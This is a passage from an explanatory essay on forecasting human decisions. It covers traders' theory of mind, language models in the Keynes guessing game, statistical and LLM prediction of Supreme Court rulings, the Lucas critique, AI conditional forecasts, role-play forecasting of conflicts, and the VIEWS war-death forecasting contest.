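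Traders with stronger theory of mind tended to earn more in this setting, and so did those with stronger cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a tempting first answer before giving it. Corgnet and colleagues concluded that traders need both skills. Theory of mind helps a trader judge whether a price movement carries information, but the trader still has to work out what that information is.

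The same skill may be harmful in a bubble, when an asset's price rises far above what it will ever pay its owner. For *In the Mind of the Market* (2013), De Martino and colleagues scanned the brains of about 20 people as they traded at prices recorded in earlier laboratory markets, some of which had bubbles. A brain area associated with inferring intentions responded to unusual patterns in other traders' orders. During bubbles, this area seemed to influence a second one, which tracks how much a person values things, and this made participants more inclined to keep buying at inflated prices. Participants may have taken a rush of orders as a sign that other traders had information about the asset, when those traders were only reacting to each other's orders.

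This was less clearly a failure to predict people. Buying into a bubble makes money for anyone who sells before it bursts, and a trader who expects others to keep buying can be right for some time. The brain scans also can't show how much money anyone lost by using theory of mind. Together with the insider experiments, the scans suggest that inferring other people's reasons helps when those people have information but can mislead when they don't. A forecaster who assumes that every trade has a good reason would do worse in a bubble than one who only compares the price with the asset's expected payments.

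### Language models in the guessing game

Language models can explain Keynes's contest because they have read a great deal about it, but that doesn't show they can predict how people will play. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models the rules of 16 earlier experiments and a description of the opponents, and recorded 50 guesses from each model in each experiment. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may play differently.

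The models usually chose lower numbers than people had. *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, HSE University's press release about the research, says the models often lose by playing "too smart." But a guess below the human average isn't necessarily too low, because the winning number is also below that average. The table shows the four large-group experiments for which the paper gives a human average, along with the number that would have won.

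| Opponents and target | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, one half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

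Of the 20 model averages, 11 are below the winning number and 9 are above it. Llama clearly overrated its human opponents. The two GPT models underrated them in three of the four experiments, and Claude was off by only about three points on average. These results don't support the claim that language models generally overrate human opponents.

The experiment isn't a clean test of forecasting, either. The researchers told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so a model may have imitated a typical student instead of trying to beat one. The results also depended on the wording of the instructions. When they rewrote the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average in the second experiment rose from 22 to 34.

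The models adjusted their guesses to the opponents described to them. In one pair of experiments, Claude's guesses averaged 8.5 against people described as scoring high on a test of cognitive reflection, and 27.9 against people described as scoring low. Claude may have worked out how each group would reason, or it may have learned to associate clever opponents with low numbers, and we can't tell which from the guesses alone.

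The two-player game is more revealing because zero can't lose, whatever the opponent believes. Two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower of two different numbers, so the lower number wins. None of the models reliably recognized this. GPT-4o mini explained in one reply that inexperienced students would probably choose about 50, that two thirds of this is 33, and that others might think of that too, so it chose 22. It went through the steps of reasoning about what others would think, which doesn't matter in this game. Most people make the same mistake, including many who attend conferences on decision-making.

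Researchers have also let language models trade with each other. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a type of laboratory market in which people regularly produce bubbles even though they know what the asset is worth. The models mostly traded close to that value, with much smaller bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's do, just as simulated voters varied less than real ones. Forecasters who relied on such models to predict a human market would probably miss the bubble.

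People make the opposite kind of error by overestimating the models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three. The students' guesses averaged 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2 to 15.3 percent, and those students said they expected the models to reason well or to cooperate. In *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?*, Di Cagno and Lin (2025) similarly found that people overestimated opponents who were getting AI advice.

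The students were wrong about the models, which both chose 50. The models were already old versions when the experiment took place in April 2024. Against two opponents who choose 50, any lower number wins. Someone who picked zero would have brought the average down to 33.3 and the target to 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. The students who most overrated the models therefore won, and they could not tell from their winnings that they had misjudged their opponents.

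## Court rulings and economic policy: forecasting before and after the rules change

US Supreme Court rulings are well suited to forecasting without modeling beliefs, because the same nine justices often serve together for years, their past votes are public, and nearly every case ends with the Court affirming or reversing the lower court's ruling. Economic policy is less suited to this approach, because a new policy can change what people expect and therefore how they respond to it.

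### The 2002 Supreme Court contest

Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, compared a statistical model with legal experts on the cases the Court heard in the term that began in October 2002. Their colleague Theodore Ruger was lead author of a longer account published the same year. The model used six facts about each case:

- which appeals court it came from
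- the area of law
- what kind of party was asking for a reversal, such as an employer or the federal government
- what kind of party was on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the party asking for a reversal argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The researchers built *classification trees*, sequences of simple questions that end in a prediction, from 628 cases the same nine justices had already decided together. Two trees predicted whether a ruling would be unanimous. If they gave no clear answer, nine more predicted how each justice would vote. The trees reflected the justices' leanings as shown by their past votes (they predicted a liberal vote from John Paul Stevens in nearly every case) but contained nothing about anyone's reasoning.

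The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. They predicted cases in their own fields before oral argument, using any information they liked. In about two thirds of their survey responses, they rated the justices' policy preferences on the issue as important to the prediction. So they were using beliefs about what the justices wanted, along with their knowledge of the law.

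| | Case outcomes predicted correctly | Justices' votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Legal experts | 59.1% | 67.9% |

The experts did slightly better on votes and much worse on outcomes, largely because of Sandra Day O'Connor. She often cast the deciding vote, and the experts predicted her votes less accurately than any other justice's. In a case decided 5–4, an expert could predict the other eight votes correctly and still get the ruling wrong by missing hers. The experts were best at predicting the most liberal and most conservative justices, whose votes were the easiest to guess from ideology.

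The experts did better than the model on the eight cases about judicial power, which mostly involved narrow points of procedure. In one of these, *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The experts also predicted votes better than the model in the five cases about the division of power between the states and the federal government. These are small samples, but the pattern makes sense because the experts had read the statutes and precedents, and their advantage was greatest where those mattered more than a justice's politics. This supports the value of legal knowledge more than the value of understanding the justices.

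All six facts were the same for two cases about race in admissions at the University of Michigan, so the model's tree for O'Connor predicted that she would vote to reverse in both. She voted against the undergraduate program but for the law school's. Any method limited to those six facts would have got one of her votes wrong.

The gap depends partly on how the experts are scored. If the experts' majority view on each case counts as one prediction, and ties are left out, they got about 66 percent of cases right. The remaining gap could be due to chance, since the contest covered only 68 cases. Martin and colleagues also found that a programming bug had altered the forecasts they first posted online, and they later replaced them with corrected ones.

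Both methods should also be compared with the much simpler method of predicting a reversal every time. The Court chooses its cases, and it tends to choose those in which it suspects the lower court was wrong. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, calculates that always predicting a reversal would have been right in 73 percent of cases in the term that began in October 2024. If the Court reversed about as often in the 2002 term, this method would have been more accurate than the individual experts and nearly as accurate as the model.

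### When the justices change

The 2002 model worked only for those nine justices. William Rehnquist died in 2005 and O'Connor retired a few months later, so two of the trees no longer applied to a sitting justice. Some of the other trees used the predicted votes of fellow justices as inputs.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, tried to build a model that would keep working despite such changes. They tested it on decisions from 1816 to 2015, using only earlier data to predict each term. It correctly predicted 70.2 percent of case outcomes and 71.9 percent of votes. Over the last hundred years of that period, it outperformed by nearly 5 percent a baseline that ignored the details of each case.

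Stiglitz reran both models on the 2024 term and compared them with a new one. To make the new model, Stiglitz further trained the language model Llama 3.1 on briefs, lower-court rulings and oral arguments from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The table also includes FantasySCOTUS, a website where people compete to predict the Court's decisions.

| Forecasts for the 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
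|---|---|---|
| "Reverse" every time | 65% | 73% |
| 2002 model, adapted to the new Court | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues' model, using facts known at oral argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's language model | 74% | 82% |
| People on FantasySCOTUS | about 80% | 76% |

Neither of the older models predicted case outcomes better than answering "reverse" every time. Stiglitz first ran the 2002 model as its designers had intended, using only terms in which the current nine justices had served together. There were just two such terms, and accuracy fell to 66 percent of votes and 70 percent of cases. A new justice creates the same difficulty as the discredited accounts in the strike example, because the forecaster has to start a new table with very few entries.

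The language model's lead is encouraging but small. The Court decided fewer than 60 cases that term, so at 82 percent accuracy the model got only about five more cases right than always answering "reverse" would have, and three or four more than the human crowd. FantasySCOTUS users could read commentary and wait until just before a ruling to forecast, while the language model had to forecast at the end of oral argument.

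The language model's Brier score on individual votes was 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with the 0.35 from always predicting a reversal with certainty, which is an easy score to beat. Giving every vote a 65 percent chance of reversal would score 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. Compared with that baseline, reading the documents reduced the error by roughly a quarter.

### Does it help to know what a justice thinks?

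Stiglitz writes that the language model learns the justices' personalities, but that it "understands" them only in the sense of learning which features of a case go with which votes. For example, Clarence Thomas tends to vote for reversal when Sonia Sotomayor criticizes the side defending the lower court's ruling. A forecaster can use that pattern without knowing why it holds.

Some of the useful information does come from the justices' own thinking. When Stiglitz trained a version without oral arguments, it was much worse at predicting the votes of Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, but hardly any worse for Thomas, Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett. A justice who doubts one side's case often shows it in questions from the bench, and the forecaster only has to learn how those signs relate to votes.

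Cases about judicial power, where experts had the advantage in 2002, were among the easiest for the language model to predict. It had the legal documents that the older model lacked, so a statistical method could now use some knowledge that once required an expert.

Other researchers have asked general-purpose language models to predict rulings without special training. Stiglitz reports that the models Amit Haim and colleagues tested predicted 76 to 82 percent of cases correctly for the 2023 term, slightly less than the human crowd. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. They concluded that much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual split between liberals and conservatives. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in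 politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

A crude model of beliefs would lead to the same mistake. Someone who knows that six justices are conservative can infer the outcome each would like in a case about presidential power. But the justices may prefer to avoid the main question, or they may agree that the law leaves them no choice.

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested more directly whether describing a justice's views helps models predict the justice's position. They took 110 cases with one opinion for the Court and one dissent, and asked ten language models how the justice who wrote each opinion had answered the main legal question. The models were not given the justice's name. In one version, they received a profile based on the justice's earlier opinions, with scores on fourteen scales. One scale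 set natural law against legal positivism, which is roughly the question of whether law depends on morality or only on what institutions have laid down.

Without the profile, a model has the same information about both authors, who gave opposite answers, so its accuracy has to be 50 percent. Adding the profile raised average accuracy to 61.7 percent and the best model's accuracy to 71.2 percent, and the whole gain came from dissents.

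| Average across ten models | Author of the Court's opinion | Author of the dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without a profile | 91% | 9% |
| Correct with a profile | 83% | 41% |

The profile clearly contained useful information about who would disagree with the majority. But even without it, the models gave the Court's answer 91 percent of the time, better than any of the forecasters above managed on undecided cases. The models probably remembered many of the rulings, which date from 2025 or earlier, so the experiment is better evidence about identifying dissenters than about forecasting rulings. The models may also have used the fourteen scores mainly to work out whether a justice was liberal or conservative, in which case a single label would have helped nearly as much.

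SCOTUSbot, described in The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*, is the Court forecaster closest in form to a belief model. It builds a "digital twin" of each justice from votes, speeches and writings. The magazine calls two earlier versions reasonably accurate on important rulings, but we can't tell from that whether the speeches and writings made the forecasts more accurate than votes alone would have.

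### The Lucas critique

Court forecasters usually know when their table is out of date, because the Senate has confirmed a new justice. In economics, the same people may keep working, saving and setting prices, but behave differently because their expectations of the government have changed.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. This argument is known as the *Lucas critique*. One of his examples was a tax credit for investment. How much firms invest in response depends on whether they think the credit will last, so data from a temporary credit can be a poor guide to a permanent one.

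Inflation gives the best-known case. Suppose that

output = 2 × (inflation − expected inflation)

where output is the percentage by which production exceeds its normal level. Firms produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because each of them mistakes a general rise in prices for stronger demand for its own product. If they had expected the rise, they would have no reason to produce more.

For many years people expect inflation of 2 percent, and actual inflation varies a little around that figure. An economist who fits a line to the data without thinking about expectations will find

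output = 2 × inflation − 4

The fitted line describes the past perfectly. It also implies that if the central bank raised inflation to 5 percent, output would be 6 percent above normal. The bank tries it, and at first output rises as predicted. But once people expect 5 percent inflation, output is 2 × (5 − 5) = 0 percent above normal, and the country has higher inflation with no extra output. If the bank then cuts inflation back to 2 percent while people still expect 5, output falls to 6 percent below normal, although the fitted line predicts no loss.

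How wrong the line is, and for how long, depends on how quickly people adjust their expectations. Suppose that each year they move their expectations halfway toward what actually happened. The last column shows the forecast of an economist who accounts for expectations but assumes that people adjust them immediately.

| Year of 5% inflation | Expected inflation | Actual output | Forecast from fitted line | Forecast assuming immediate adjustment |
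|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | +6.0% | +6% | 0% |
| 2 | 3.5% | +3.0% | +6% | 0% |
| 3 | 4.25% | +1.5% | +6% | 0% |
| 4 | 4.63% | +0.75% | +6% | 0% |

In the first year, the line's forecast is exactly right and the belief model's is off by 6 points. The two are equally wrong in the second year, and the belief model is better from the third year on. The economist needs to know how fast beliefs will change as well as that they matter. A yearly survey would provide the missing figure for expected inflation, much as a poll lets an election forecaster avoid modeling voters.

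Lucas's argument became influential partly because of what happened in the 1970s. Between 1965 and 1975, US inflation rose from 1.6 to 9.1 percent and unemployment rose from 4.5 to 8.5 percent, although older models implied that higher inflation should bring lower unemployment. Lucas and Thomas Sargent later called this a massive failure of those models. But oil prices also roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which could have raised both inflation and unemployment even if people's expectations had stayed the same.

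Lucas accepted that the major models of the time could forecast well in the short term, but argued that this had no bearing on whether they could predict the effects of a new policy. His critique therefore supports the argument that forecasting requires modeling beliefs, but only for forecasts made across a change of policy.

### How often does the critique matter?

Christopher Sims replied in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (1982) that real changes of policy regime are rare. Most central bank decisions, such as raising interest rates somewhat earlier than usual, resemble ones people have seen before. People's expectations already allow for such decisions, so a statistical model fitted to past decisions can reasonably predict the effect of another one. In the inflation example, an occasional surprise of 4 percent would still raise output by 4 points, but the model's predictions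 would start to fail if the bank tried to surprise people every year.

For *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature that cited Lucas and found virtually no evidence that the critique mattered in practice. The usual test estimates two relationships, one for how policymakers behave and one for how the public responds. If policymakers change their behavior and the critique applies, the public's response should shift too. If the estimated response stays the same despite the change, people either didn't revise their expectations or didn't act on the revision. In their view, Lucas had proved only that the problem was possible.

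However, the test may be too weak to detect the problem. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001), Jesper Lindé applied the test to data from a simulated economy designed so that the critique was true. With samples about as long as economists usually have, the test often failed to detect that the critique applied.

In the inflation example, suppose a change of policy raises expected inflation only from 2 to 2.5 percent. The fitted line then shifts down by one point, from 2 × inflation − 4 to 2 × inflation − 5. If other events typically move output by 3 points from one quarter to the next, an economist would need about 18 years of data on each side of the change for that shift to be twice its standard error, and few policies last that long.

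Glenn Rudebusch reached a similar conclusion about the United States in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005). The Federal Reserve's behavior had changed over several decades, yet purely statistical models of the economy often appeared stable. Rudebusch showed that both findings could be true in an economy where people look ahead, because the policy changes had been fairly small and the statistical relationships were not very sensitive to them. A forecaster could therefore have ignored the critique for decades with little loss of accuracy, but that might not hold after a bigger policy change.

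Economists include expectations in models mainly to keep the models stable when policy changes, but this works only if the models get those expectations right. In *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (2003), Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some of the forward-looking models they examined were less stable than simpler ones based only on past data.

### Do models with expectations forecast better?

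Many central banks now use *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan based on the prices, wages and interest rates they expect. The standard assumption is that these expectations match the model's own predictions, so the beliefs come from theory rather than from evidence about what people think.

Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak tested a leading DSGE model in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010). They compared its forecasts of US inflation and economic growth with those of a statistical model and of professional forecasters, including the Federal Reserve's staff, using only the data available at the time. The DSGE model's forecasts were about as accurate as the others, but all of them were very poor and of little use for predicting how inflation or growth would change.

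The poor forecasts don't necessarily mean the models are wrong, because the test covered a calm period in which the Federal Reserve was working to keep inflation steady. A good thermostat turns up the heating when it gets cold outside, so the weather stops predicting the temperature indoors. Similarly, if a central bank counters every predictable rise in inflation, only unpredictable changes remain. Edge and Gürkaynak concluded that forecast accuracy in such a period is a bad way to judge whether a model describes the economy correctly.

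Later comparisons didn't produce a clear winner either. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi, in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (2013), found that simple statistical models tended to forecast growth better a few months ahead, while the DSGE model did better further out. For inflation it was the other way around.

A model with expectations did rather well on a harder test, the financial crisis of 2008. In *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (2015), Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide used a pre-crisis type of DSGE model, estimated on data up to the third quarter of 2008. Once they added the jump in financial stress at the end of that year, the model predicted a deep recession with only a modest fall in inflation, which is roughly what followed. But they did this years later, when they knew which features a model would need. They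 also measured financial stress using market interest rates, which already reflected investors' fears, so some of the information about beliefs came from investors rather than from the model's theory of them.

McDonald and Shalizi raised a more basic doubt in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022). They took a standard DSGE model and randomly swapped its data series, so that the series labeled inflation might really be hours worked. The model often fit the swapped data almost as well as the real data, and in many cases better, even when predicting data it hadn't seen. Its equations describe households that plan ahead, but since it can fit mislabeled data this well, its accuracy probably doesn't come from describing households correctly. Its forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that its assumptions about their beliefs are right.

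### Asking an AI what would happen if

Someone choosing a policy needs a *conditional forecast*, a prediction of what will happen if a stated event or policy comes about. AI forecasters have caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs around late 2025, the models available at the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what the conditional questions meant.

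Experts who talked to Alexander expected AIs to get better at forecasting gradually. In November 2026 they thought AIs were still worse than top human forecasters, and wouldn't guess how AIs compared with an average intelligent person. The institute is preparing a new benchmark that should allow a better comparison in 2027.

Good evidence is scarce because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. For example, a forecast of inflation after a tariff can't be checked if no government imposes the tariff. In the LessWrong post *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable*, a researcher who had studied forecast accuracy for years wrote that, as far as they could tell, nobody had ever evaluated conditional forecasts. The institute's test suggests that this claim was slightly too strong.

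Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision maker. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates in 80 percent of years when prices are already under pressure and in 20 percent of other years. Prices are under pressure in half of all years.

| Chance of high inflation next year | Bank raises rates | Bank leaves rates alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prices already under pressure | 50% | 70% |
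| No pressure | 10% | 20% |
| Conditional forecast | 42% | 30% |
| Causal forecast | 30% | 45% |

Raising rates lowers the chance of high inflation in both kinds of year. But 80 percent of rate rises happen when prices are under pressure, so the correct conditional forecast after a rise is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 percent. A policymaker who compared this with the 30 percent in the next column might conclude that raising rates causes inflation. She needs a *causal forecast*, an estimate of what would happen if the bank raised rates whatever the circumstances. This forecast weights the two kinds of year equally, giving a 30 percent chance of high inflation with a rise and 45 percent without one.

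Alexander suggests that an AI could build causal forecasts from conditional ones. It would make a separate forecast for each combination of relevant circumstances, then change only the decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask of a person but might just cost more with an AI. At least one company already does something similar, though Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works.

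Another approach is to make causal forecasts only for certain kinds of decisions. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* says that its AI can make them when one person makes the decision, the AI has all the relevant context, the decision will happen soon, and it is hard to reverse. The requirement for full context probably matters a lot, because if the AI already knows whether prices are under pressure, it learns nothing more about the economy from the bank's decision to raise rates. These are the company's own claims about its product, and few people have a decision so separate from everyone else's.

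Both approaches still face the difficulty Lucas described. The economist in the inflation example could have accounted for every circumstance in the past data and still predicted a gain of 6 points, because people had never expected 5 percent inflation before. An AI would have to work out how a new policy changes expectations, or find a close enough parallel in another country or period.

### Replaying a game with one change

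Researchers can check a causal forecast by rerunning a computer game, which they can't do with an economy. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), an experiment from the Forecasting Research Institute, used Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization* in which several civilizations found cities, develop technology, trade and fight. The researchers saved each game at turn 60 and gave language models a written report on it. The models then forecast, for example, whether a civilization would have more than 25 cities by turn 240.

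For the causal questions, the researchers copied the saved game, changed one thing and continued the game. In one version they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in the other they added 500 gold to its treasury. They then compared forecasts of the altered game made with and without knowledge of the change. Knowing about the change improved each of the nine models' average scores, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

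A separate trial with Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. The model's Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50 percent every time. The researchers took this to mean that the model was reacting to the content of the condition, not just to the word "if." It may have overestimated the new government's effect or gotten the direction of that effect wrong.

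The two results may be compatible. If the switch makes a game much harder to predict, information about the switch could improve a forecast but still leave it far less accurate than a forecast of an unaltered game. Lee and colleagues describe the experiments as demonstrations. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Freeciv also leaves out the part of the problem that depends on beliefs, because its other civilizations follow fixed rules written by programmers. When a neighbor becomes a republic, they don't try to predict whether it will now be slower to go to war, or arm themselves because they expect others to make that prediction. With enough replays, an AI could learn to forecast the effects of the change without representing anyone's expectations. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at this game may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. They suggest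 adding simulations such as Concordia, in which AI-driven characters interact socially, to test whether models can predict how others behave under social pressure.

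## Wars and negotiations: statistics, expert judgment and role-play

A company that wants to know how its rivals will behave can ask people to play them. In 1999 the New Zealand government split what remained of its electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, which would compete with them, had its own executives play the new companies' managers in a series of trading simulations. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected of real managers that Contact ignored the results. One of its managers later said that the simulations had been right and that the company had suffered for ignoring them.

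Green (2002) tells this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, then tests whether role-play predicts real disputes better than thinking about them does.

### Acting out a dispute

Green used six real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognize. Some participants, mostly students, read a description of a dispute and picked the likeliest decision from a short list. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same by email. Other students role-played the dispute. Each read about one role and adopted it before reading about the dispute. They then met in those roles and negotiated, usually for up to an hour, and their decision counted as their forecast.

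Using only their judgment, 290 people made 207 forecasts, while 21 game theorists made 99 and 933 role-players produced 158. Unaided judgment was right 28 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent, and role-play 64 percent.

Most of the game theorists' advantage came from one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its drugs. The consumers on the other side of the dispute weren't present. The directors acted in their own interest, as simple game theory assumes, and 84 percent of the game theorists' forecasts were correct. In the other five cases, where the parties had to deal with each other, game theorists got 28 percent right and unaided judges 27 percent.

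In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) left out the drug company and added three disputes. The combined results cover 354 forecasts from unaided judgment, 101 from game theorists and 105 from role-plays.

| Percentage of forecasts correct | Random guess | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
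| Dutch artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners divide revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One phone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel executives consider buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
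| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Before hearing the results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts guessed how well the methods would do. Their median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-play.

### Imagining the other side

People often advise negotiators to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong tested this advice in *Role Thinking* (2011). They asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 second-year university students to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision. Across nine disputes, the naval students were right 31 percent of the time and the second-year students 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Groups that acted out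 the same disputes were right 60 percent of the time.

Green's explanation is that acting out a dispute is more realistic than thinking about it. Someone who only thinks about a dispute has to predict each offer and the replies that follow. If she predicts each of four replies correctly 75 percent of the time, she gets the whole sequence right only about 32 percent of the time (0.75⁴). Her forecast of the final decision may be right more often, because several sequences can lead to the same decision. Role-players can react differently from the real parties, but they actually receive the offers, so they don't have to imagine how angry an insulting one would make them.

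Role-play also involves more people, with about six players per forecast on average and ten in the steel case. But pooling opinions doesn't seem to explain the difference in accuracy. When Green took the most common forecast in each of the eight disputes, the game theorists' was right in three and the role-players' in seven. Extra time doesn't explain the difference either, since game theorists who spent longer on their forecasts were no more accurate.

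These results count against the idea that forecasters do well by working out what others believe and want. The students in the 2011 experiment tried to do that and barely beat guessing. Role-play still relies on beliefs, because each player is a person who knows what one side wants. But the forecaster who organizes it doesn't need to model those beliefs and only has to count the players' decisions, much like a pollster who asks voters who they think will win.

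### Were the disputes a fair test?

Researchers may be drawn to disputes that ended in surprising ways, which would make people who reason about them look worse at forecasting than they are. In three of the eight cases, unaided judges did much worse than random guessing, so the descriptions probably misled them. But the role-players read the same descriptions and did better in all three.

Commentators on the 2002 experiments suggested that game theorists might forecast other kinds of conflict better. Green therefore chose the three new disputes to resemble ones that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39 percent, but role-plays of the same disputes were 63 percent accurate.

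In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), Armstrong argued that the design had, if anything, favored the game theorists. He was not a neutral judge, because 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in Green's first paper came from research he had summarized or carried out. A replication by skeptics would be more convincing.

Green also admits that the game theorists don't seem to have built formal models, so the experiments tested game theorists more than game theory. The researchers also wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the disputes were over, so the right answer was always on the list. Someone forecasting a live dispute has to write the list before the outcome is known and may leave out what actually happens.

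Forecasters can also compare a dispute with similar past cases, which takes fewer resources than role-play. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, people who did this in a structured way were right 45 percent of the time, while experts who used no formal method were right about a third of the time. Structured comparison was still less accurate than role-play.

Language models could now play the parties at almost no cost. Researchers have had them play wargames, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites a comparison in which they behaved differently from human experts. A wargame about an imaginary crisis has no real outcome, so it can't show which players would forecast better. Repeating Green's experiments with language models would allow forecasts to be checked against real outcomes, but Green put the descriptions on the internet, and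 a model's training data may include both the disputes and their results.

### Forecasting deaths in war

Governments and aid agencies can't organize a role-play for every country every month, so many of them use statistical forecasts. One source of these forecasts is the Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Norway and Sweden, which predicts how many people will die each month in armed conflicts that involve a government. It covers every country, and squares of land about 55 kilometers across in Africa and the Middle East.

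*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 13 teams made such forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. The teams also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October. They had to give a range of possible death tolls and the probability of each, because even a small chance of a very bloody month matters for planning.

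The main score extends the Brier score from yes-or-no questions to numbers. For each possible death toll, it takes the forecast probability that deaths will be at or below that number. It subtracts 1 if they were and 0 if they weren't, squares the difference, and adds up the results. Lower scores are better. Hegre and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts:

| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 101 people die |
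|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of no deaths, 10% chance of 101 | 101 × 0.1² = 1.01 | 101 × 0.9² = 81.81 |
| 50% chance of no deaths, 50% chance of 120 | 30 | 30 |

If these were the only two possible outcomes, the first forecast would score better on average unless the chance of 101 deaths was above 36 percent. In most places, forecasting zero works well because 87 percent of the monthly country figures are zero.

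The organizers compared the entries with several forecasts that require almost no modeling. One predicts no deaths anywhere. Another, the status quo forecast, repeats the death toll from the last month of data. A third, called *conflictology*, treats the tolls of the last 12 months as equally likely. The table gives their average scores for countries.

| Year | No deaths anywhere | Same as the last month | Conflictology |
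|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |
| Average | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 |

Conflictology, which bases its forecast only on the last year's deaths, has proved hard to beat. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the contest, reported that in February 2025 conflictology led the rankings for both countries and squares of land. It was ahead of teams that had used neural networks, topics from news reports and data on relations between armed groups. The contest still had months to run, and a few large wars can change the rankings.

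### Continuing wars and new ones

Past deaths are a good guide to future fighting because people who fought last month usually have both the means and the motive to fight next month. A forecaster can rely on this without knowing the motive. According to PRIO, conflicts tend to recur in the same places and spread to nearby ones, and models that capture these patterns do well with very few other inputs. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes a neural network that uses only the time and place of past violence. It outperformed the 2020 VIEWS model, which also used data on protests, politics and geography.

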